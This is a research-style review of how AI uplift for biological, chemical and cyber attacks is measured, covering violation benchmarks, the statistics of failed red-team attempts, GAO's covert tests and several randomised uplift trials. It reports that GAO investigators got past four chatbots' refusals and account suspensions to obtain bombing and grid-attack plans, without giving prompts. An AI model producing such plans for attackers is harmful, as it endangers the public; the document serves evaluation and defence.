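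The gap is mainly in propensity. A reply could count as a violation whether or not its code would run, so the results do not show that the open-weight model is better at attacking computers. A closed model that refused nearly everything may be able to write much better attack code. The figures do show which models would refuse an attacker least often, and Oathout and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can turn to a more permissive one. A developer's safeguards therefore prevent harm only to the extent that its model is more useful than the freely available alternatives.

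The 44% rate depends on which prompts Scale's writers chose, so it doesn't estimate the share of attackers who would get what they wanted. An attacker can also hold a long conversation after a first refusal, which would tend to raise the chance of success. Errors by the judge matter most for models with the lowest scores. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a hundred, a model with no violations would score about 1%. The results therefore give little reason to rank the two best models against each other.

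### RAND's comparison of attack plans

A violation rate doesn't show what the attacker could have done without the model. Mouton, Lucas and Guest tried to make that comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024). Teams of researchers played the role of hostile groups and planned a biological attack under practical constraints. The organisers randomly assigned teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts then scored how viable each plan was.

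They found no statistically significant difference between the plans' scores. Plans from teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only plans, and plans from teams with a second model scored slightly above them.

Many people found this reassuring at the time, and it was useful evidence about the chatbots of that period. But only 36 people took part, working in teams, so there were few plans to compare and the study could have detected only a large effect. The teams also used public versions of the models, with safeguards that sometimes led them to refuse to help, and those versions are now several generations old. Later trials of planning, covered in the next section, have found gains with newer models, including a statistically significant one among biologists with doctorates.

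### What sixty failures leave open

Red teams sometimes try many times to obtain harmful help and never succeed. Suppose 60 independent tries all fail. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with rates much above 5%, but it is compatible with lower ones.

In general, if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

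p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The table's last column shows what the remaining uncertainty could mean if an attacker made 100 tries of the same kind.

| Tries, all of them failures | Highest success rate still open | Chance of at least one success in 100 more tries at that rate |
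|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Testers could fail sixty times to obtain harmful help from a product that would almost certainly provide it to an attacker who kept trying. To rule out a success rate of one in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 failed attempts.

Even these figures are optimistic, because tries are rarely independent. Suppose the team's 60 tries were six approaches repeated ten times each, and each approach either always worked or never did. The team would then have made only six informative tries, and could rule out only rates above 39%. The rule also applies only to tries like the ones the team made, not to those of a more skilled attacker or to tries on the next version of the model.

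### The covert tests of 2026

A striking success is just as easy to misread. The best-known recent case is an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results, which GAO published in November 2026. In spring 2026, investigators set out to obtain attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. All four platforms' safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO describes as common.

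Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that the investigators posed as ordinary users and ran the tests without the developers' knowledge. This is a strength of the design because the investigators faced the same products and account checks as any customer, and no company could prepare for the tests.

GAO did not disclose the prompts or which platform produced which plan. That is reasonable for safety, but it prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests. The companies could see the findings on request, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four say they have improved their products since.

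One company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, its model had answered about a third benignly, refused about a third and redirected about a third towards something less harmful, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Those categories leave almost no room for harmful answers, yet the investigators obtained a plan. Perhaps the proportions were only rough, or perhaps some answers that looked benign individually were harmful in combination, which is why Scale's graders score whole conversations.

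ABC News also reports that the investigators ran the test once on each platform. At 95% confidence, one success in one run shows only that a platform's true success rate is above about 5%. If all four platforms had the same rate, four successes in four runs would put it above roughly 47%. These rates are for a determined effort lasting hours, which is the relevant measure for a threat model about a determined attacker. The rate per prompt was evidently far lower.

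The tests cannot rank the platforms, because each was tested only once and GAO had randomly assigned them to two different scenarios. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and the test design supports this objection.

GAO judged the plans' viability using its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. FedScoop reports that the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. Their confirmation is much better evidence of technical soundness than the testers' own opinion. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, said that a terrorist could walk away with "a concrete playbook for how to carry out a deadly attack". That is a fair description of the output, but nobody tested whether a person without training could carry out the plans.

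The tests also lacked a baseline, because all four used a chatbot and no investigators did the same job with only a search engine. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new but says that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. "Weeks or months" is therefore an estimate rather than a test result. If it is right, the time saved could matter a great deal, because a plot that takes months gives the police longer to notice it.

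The same gap makes it hard to settle the dispute over the transcripts that Relman and other scientists gave to the New York Times. The scientists consider the chatbots' answers dangerous, while the companies reply that their tools do not provide enough information to cause real-world harm, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. A transcript can show that a safeguard failed, but not how much of the answer a reader could have found in a library or how often other users would receive it.

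GAO could improve the covert tests by also giving the same assignment, with the same 12 hours, to similar investigators who had only the internet. Experts would score both sets of plans without knowing which came from a chatbot, and the investigators would repeat the exercise several times on each platform. If the internet-only plans were just as good, the tests would mainly show that safeguards had failed to withhold help already available elsewhere. If they were much worse, the tests would show that the chatbots gave investigators a real advantage in planning.

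## Uplift trials scored on written or digital work

Unlike GAO's tests, an uplift trial includes people who work without the model, so researchers can measure how much it helps. In the trials described here, participants submit written or digital work, such as answers to questions, a plan or software. Nobody has to handle a pathogen or hire a laboratory, so these trials are safer and cheaper than tests of physical work.

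Two works from 2026 explain how to run an uplift trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines that draw on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, though nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better trials. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and describe what goes wrong in practice.

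### How researchers design a trial

The threat model should determine the task and the participants, but researchers can rarely recruit the people they are worried about. Students or professionals have to stand in for terrorists, for example, and their motives and incentives differ. Cost also limits recruitment. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. A trial can usually cover only one of many routes to a harmful outcome, so a model that adds nothing on that route may still help on another.

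Researchers must also decide what the control group, the participants without the model, may use. Uplift is measured against people's best alternative, but "internet only" needs a definition now that search engines and many other ordinary tools include AI. The best alternative may even be another model. If an attacker could download a capable open-weight model for free, a trial that compares a new model with a search engine will overstate what the new release adds. But if a developer always compares with the latest free model, each release may add little while the total help available keeps growing, which one practitioner likened to a slowly boiling frog. A trial with both kinds of control group would separately measure what the new release adds and how much AI helps in total.

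Researchers then assign participants to groups at random. If participants share a classroom or an office, those with the model may pass on what they learn to those without it, so it can be better to randomise whole classes or teams. Researchers can also sort participants by their experience with AI and randomise within each level, so that one group does not end up with most of the skilled users.

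Participants' skill with AI can change the result considerably. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model at first, and perhaps much more after six months of practice. Researchers can train participants, select people who already use AI well, or measure skill and adjust for it in the analysis. Training makes sense for estimating what people could do with the model a few years from now, but it would exaggerate how much the model helps the public today.

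The model can change during a trial. One practitioner's team found that a model with the same name had begun to refuse far more often, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some participants before others, people in the same group receive different treatments. Researchers can avoid both problems by pinning the version, which means arranging for one version to stay available and unchanged until the trial ends.

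Keeping AI away from the control group is harder than keeping a drug away from patients, because anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. Researchers can lend the control group restricted laptops, block websites, monitor use and keep the groups apart. Practitioners also suggested letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty, so that researchers can exclude their data. But the participants who cheated may be the ones who were struggling, and excluding them would then make the control group look more capable than it was.

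Participants know whether they have a chatbot, since no placebo exists for one, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Graders can be kept from knowing who had the model, but an attentive grader might guess correctly from the writing. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. Readers of a trial also need to know how well the graders agreed with one another. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) include this among the details that developers should publish about tests of chemical and biological capability, though their standard mainly covers question-and-answer tests.

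Finally, before collecting any data, researchers should register a time-stamped plan that names the main outcome and the statistical test. Otherwise they can look at many outcomes and report whichever one favours their conclusion. If a model makes no difference to any of ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At 0.005, the level that *Principles and Guidelines* sets for new causal claims, the chance is about 5%. Publicly registering a trial about weapons could reveal sensitive methods, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure register.

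### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 10% succeed with a model. Researchers who want to detect this doubling usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, which is the chance of a significant result when the model makes no difference. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of people they need in each group is about

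(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the squared difference between the success rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The table shows how this number changes with other choices.

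| Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | Significance level | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 80% | about 430 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.005 | 80% | about 730 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 95% | about 715 |
| 5% | 25% | 0.05 | 95% | about 76 |

*Principles and Guidelines* justifies the 0.005 significance level by arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a level of 0.05 with at least 95% power, because they consider overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe worse than a false alarm. Their priority seems right for a company deciding whether to add safeguards, since it can remove unnecessary ones later. The stricter level suits a scientific claim that other researchers will build on.

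Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence testing before anyone claims that a model is safe, because a non-significant result is not enough. In equivalence testing, researchers state beforehand the largest effect they would consider harmless, and claim safety only if the data rule out a larger one.

Few trials come close to 430 people per group. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Two groups of 55 would have 80% power only if the model raised the success rate from 5% to about 23%. Trials need even more people if some of the control group cheat. If a fifth of them secretly used the model and benefited as much as the group given it, the control group's success rate would rise from 5% to 6%. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 720 people per group instead of 430.

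Researchers need fewer people if they score the work on a scale instead of recording only success or failure. About 63 people per group are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). Many uplift trials therefore award points, but a plan that earns more points would not necessarily work.

### Beginners with models, and models on their own

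Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology beginners eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, including questions from the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Ten, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English or film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models, and each typically did one long coding or design task. Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

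Access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of roughly 3.5, which is a large effect. Zhang and colleagues describe the beginners with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on a test about human pathogens it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%.

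Beginners with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the virology test, the experts scored 22.2%. That comparison favours the beginners, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could use a search engine but not a model. It is still fair evidence that beginners with a model and plenty of time can match experts working under those limits.

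The trial has other weaknesses. The results on written questions depend on only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order rather than a random one. Someone who learned a technique from a model on Monday could use it without the model on Tuesday, which would make the measured uplift too small. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, so they may have used the models better than most beginners would.

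Models did not help participants on one long virology task, where the average score was 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. If so, much of the help a model gives on such tasks may come from finding the right source.

The trial also measured how well the models did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues explain why a study should report three results: the person alone, the model alone and both together. Their uplift ratio divides the joint score by the person's solo score, and their synergy ratio divides it by the higher of the two solo scores. The synergy ratio is above 1 only if the pair outscored both the person alone and the model alone.

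| Test | Beginners with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 27.8% | 10.7% |

On the molecular biology test, the synergy ratio is at most 0.51, so beginners would have nearly doubled their score by handing in the models' answers unchanged. Caution may partly explain their lower scores, because beginners who cannot judge the subject will sometimes reject a correct answer. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

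The gain on Humanity's Last Exam looks like synergy, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the back-and-forth between person and model, but leaked questions may explain some of it. A few participants found the exam questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

A trial that reported only the two human groups would have shown a large uplift, but not that the models could do better still. On several of these tests, people could gain more from the same models by learning when to trust them, so the measured uplift is probably lower than what these models could provide.

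Safeguards seemed to present little obstacle. Among participants with access to models, 89.6% gave no indication in their written comments that they had trouble getting past the safeguards, though some may have met refusals without mentioning them.

### Experienced programmers who misjudged their own speed

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, participants who had access to models and said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% on average. A trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, showed in 2025 that people can be just as wrong about how much a model helps them.

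METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 real tasks in large projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. This design compares each developer with themselves, so differences in skill between developers matter much less.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval about 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Paskov and colleagues cite this trial as a reason to call the term "uplift study" a misnomer.

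The result does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general, because these developers knew their projects thoroughly, which left less for a model to contribute, and they used tools from early 2025 that are now several generations old. The gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured effect will probably stay relevant for longer. If skilled professionals can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own daily work, surveys that ask people how much a model helped them are weak evidence of uplift.

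METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported different results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered both estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR's figures likely understate the gain.

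Other researchers will face the same problem as AI becomes part of ordinary work. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using staggered product launches. A company often cannot give a new tool to everyone at once. If it chooses who gets the tool first for reasons unrelated to skill, those still waiting can serve as a control group. This works for useful products but would not work for a weapons trial, which needs a harmful task and a secure setting.

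### Planning trials at OpenAI and Anthropic

The trials that have most influenced decisions about biological weapons ask participants to write a plan, which experts grade. In 2024, OpenAI ran one of the first, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. OpenAI used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, unlike RAND in its red-team study that year.

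Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) classes the trial's result as mild uplift at most. But the trial had only about 25 people in each arm, which gave it 80% power to detect differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

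OpenAI also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, a result would need a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05 to count as significant. This reduces false positives, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that it can cause researchers to miss real risks. They ask researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected results.

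The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial that used smaller groups, of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Plans from people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's, and plans from people with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues note that the uplift Anthropic found contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

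These are ratios of average scores, so they do not mean that people with Opus 4 were 2.53 times as likely to succeed. If the control group averaged 20 points out of 100, the Opus 4 group would average about 51, and every plan in both groups might still fail.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a trial for Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point scale and separately checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 33 submissions came from 28 people and five runs in which the model worked alone as an agent.

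| Who wrote the protocol | Submissions | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Another six biologists had only the internet. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for the internet-only group, and Anthropic reports that the difference was statistically significant. But nobody produced a protocol that would have worked, and even the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

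The model working alone did about as well as biologists with doctorates working with it, so the biologists seem to have added little to the written protocol. This matters for threat models involving beginners, because someone without a doctorate might get a protocol of similar quality by letting the agent run.

The sizes of the differences are less certain. In an earlier trial, ten biologists with the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. They could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. Either chance or the schedule could explain that difference, and much of the gap between 5.6 and Mythos Preview's 4.3. Small trials that find a significant difference also tend to overestimate it, because only a large observed difference can reach significance with so few people.

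In another Anthropic exercise, ten biologists with access to the model wrote plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Anthropic called this an uplift trial, although it had no control group working without the model. Expert graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They had to guess how much the model had contributed to each plan, but they could judge much more directly whether the plan was sound.

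For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. Ten people can provide only limited evidence. Even if all seven chemists with the model outscored all three without it, a two-sided test based on ranks would give a p-value of about 0.017. This is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model makes no difference, and it equals 2/120 because there are 120 ways to choose which three of ten people come last. With such a test, no result from a trial of this size could meet the 0.005 level.

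Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 on the defensive task of protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. It paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled in using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed every specialist team, and Anthropic suggested that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. In a similar Anthropic exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists were slightly ahead, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

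Both results are consistent with the model narrowing the gap between specialists and other biologists. But every team had the model, so nobody measured how large the gap would have been without it. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and seven of nine participants in the later exercise thought the task impossible without the model. Such estimates can be wrong, as METR's developers were when they judged how much AI had helped them. Having a few teams work without AI would show the model's effect much more reliably.

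Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of risk. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the earlier trials were informative. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers urge the company to scale up its evaluations with human participants and to work with third parties on new tests. Larger trials seem more urgent than new tests, because chance can strongly affect results from groups of three to twelve people.

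### What a graded plan leaves untested

A software trial can test the product itself. The developers in METR's trial changed real programs, and anyone could run the result. A trial that scores plans for producing a virus tests only the written plan, and Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect score would leave a large gap between protocol and execution. Writing a plan doesn't show whether someone can obtain materials, keep the work secret or notice that a culture looks wrong.

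Graded plans can therefore overstate how dangerous a model is, but they can also understate it. Participants in Anthropic's virus trial had 16 hours and received no feedback from experiments. A real attacker might have months, and could return to the model after each failed experiment. As a hypothetical example, suppose a protocol contains four fatal errors and the person following it has a 70% chance of finding and fixing each one. If the fixes are independent, the chance of fixing all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If the chance of fixing each error is 90%, the chance of fixing all four is about 66%. A count of errors on paper is therefore little help in estimating the chance of success unless we know how well people correct them.

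The scoring scale can also mislead. Graders usually award points for steps on a list, so they may mark down a sound but unusual approach and reward a thorough description of an unworkable one. Anthropic reduces this problem by counting critical failures separately, so that a long, detailed protocol can't make up for a fatal mistake. The count still depends on graders recognising every such mistake by reading.

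Researchers could test how well plan scores predict success by having participants write a plan for a harmless procedure and then carry it out. If people with higher-scoring plans succeeded more often, the scores would be better evidence about similar dangerous procedures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that performance on a stand-in task like this should predict at least a quarter of the variation (a correlation of about 0.5) in performance on similar tasks that the researchers did not use to build the prediction. A stand-in that just met this standard would still leave most of the variation unexplained.

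## Uplift trials at the laboratory bench

In a bench trial, participants do the physical work themselves and researchers test the cells, DNA or virus they produce, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing a written plan looks to a grader. Such trials are rare because they need a laboratory, materials and weeks of people's time. The early public ones had ten participants or fewer. The largest and longest is the one Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's capabilities in biology.

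### How the Active Site trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 adults from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Many knew some theory, since about 81% were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences. The researchers offered them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

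The trial had five tasks: micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the "core sequence", which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. The materials were low-risk and the virus was harmless. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

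Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and their only training was in safety. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, so the training could not cause a difference between the groups. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. In exit surveys, four of the 76 admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

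Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected samples labelled with code numbers and mixed the groups' samples together before assessment. Instruments measured most of the results, so assessors could not recognise a chatbot's style, as graders of written plans sometimes can. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the last session because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They still did not know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

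### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (a risk ratio of 0.79). Active Site reports the results for each task.

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
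| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where the p-value was 0.059. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This result deserves some caution because people who stay to the end of a trial are not a random sample of those who started, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. They also used one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit and reach significance more easily than tests that also allow for harm.

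More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group learned cell culture from web pages and videos, although many people had expected the skill to require a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that inexperience is a weak barrier, at least for basic techniques in a fully equipped laboratory.

Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core sequence required success at both cloning and virus production. If success at the two were independent, the rates in the table imply that about 3% of the group with models and 2% of the other group would have managed both. The actual rates were 5% and 7%, respectively. These are only a handful of people, but we would expect this pattern if some participants were more capable than others at every task.

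### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The trial was too small for success rates as low as those it found. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. Their pilot work had suggested that 58.5% of people would succeed at cloning without a model, but only 18% did.

With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had roughly a 75% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

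To get more information from the data, the researchers analysed all five tasks together, using a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

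The researchers chose this analysis after learning how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the registered comparison. But it uses much more of the data and is the better guide to the likely size of the effect. A modest benefit fits the results best. No benefit and a doubling are also possible, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

A third analysis broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning, a larger share of the group with models got through. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted all the tasks and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. When the researchers modelled how far each person got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI access helped, depending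 on the task. That is suggestive evidence that the models helped people get started and make progress, even though few in either group finished.

### How participants used the models

Participants who had access to models sent about 23 prompts a day. They searched the web less than the other group did, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although they could have photographed their work and asked what was wrong with it.

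Between the second and the eighth week, people who had access to a model became less convinced that it was helping, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the first group's disappointment probably came from the models rather than from the difficulty of the work.

Participants who used the models more did not clearly do better. In cell culture, the odds ratio linking model use to success was 1.39, but the interval of 0.71 to 2.73 is too wide to show whether more use helps. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

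Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between the models' excellent test scores and their small effect here. Beginners may lack the knowledge to ask good questions and notice bad answers, or they may need more practice with the models than four hours of training provides. The transcripts showed a further problem, which was that the models often recommended the wrong materials for cloning, though not for cell culture. People with models ordered their first materials sooner than the other group, and their orders were correct about as often.

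### Unskilled hands or wrong advice?

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND examined the cloning task more closely in November 2026. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them. A language model should be especially useful for this step because it is computational.

The original trial had counted 56 of the 77 people with access to models as past this step because their orders included the correct materials. But many people had ordered several options, including wrong ones, so the team read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The original count had made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 (21%) went on to succeed.

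| What happened to the 77 people with models | Original count | After the notebooks were checked |
|---|---|---|
| Never ordered materials | 17 | 17 |
| Used an approach that could not work | 4 | 31 |
| Used a workable approach and failed at the bench | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original count, 44 of the 65 failures looked like failures of laboratory skill. After the correction, that number fell to 17, and 31 people were found to have followed a plan that would have failed however skilled they were. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

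The true success rate for hands-on work could be lower than 41%, because people who chose the right approach may also have been more careful at the bench. Some of the 31 would probably have failed even with the right materials. If all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been roughly 25 successes, or 32% of the group. The rate in the internet-only group was 18%. If the 31 had succeeded only half as often as the others, the group's rate would have been about 24%. In either case, correct advice at this one step could have turned a slight disadvantage in cloning into a clear gain.

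The transcripts show that wrong advice from the models often led participants to make wrong choices. Some mistakes were surely the participants' own, since a beginner can ask a vague question or ignore a good answer. The distinction matters for forecasting because a developer can fix wrong advice by releasing a better model, but better models would change little if the only problem were participants' poor manual skill.

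Rodriguez and colleagues found that this had already happened. Models from 2026 recommended the correct materials and method, without the consequential mistakes of the mid-2025 models, and they handled badly written prompts much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because beginners write many bad prompts. The team expects a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on tests of the models' answers, and only another bench trial can show how many more beginners would finish the task.

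### The pilot at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had already tried to measure practical skill in a much smaller trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology lab. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant had two attempts at a three-day procedure for making bacteria produce a harmless protein.

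| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If the model made no difference, a lead at least as large as the one on the first attempt would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The lead shrinks to one person on the other two measures. An expert also briefly helped people who got stuck, which may have let some of the internet-only group finish when they would otherwise have failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

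Watching people work revealed problems that a success rate would not have shown. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, and many found its interruptions distracting. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid the button problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

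From this experience, the team argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description rather than statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to mean much. They recommend dividing the procedure into segments, letting everyone attempt each segment even after failing an earlier one, and recording the number and type of mistakes. They propose setting the number of participants at the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the study would need about 100 people, which they consider enough to notice uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would contain at least one such case only 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and raising that to 95% would take about 300 people.

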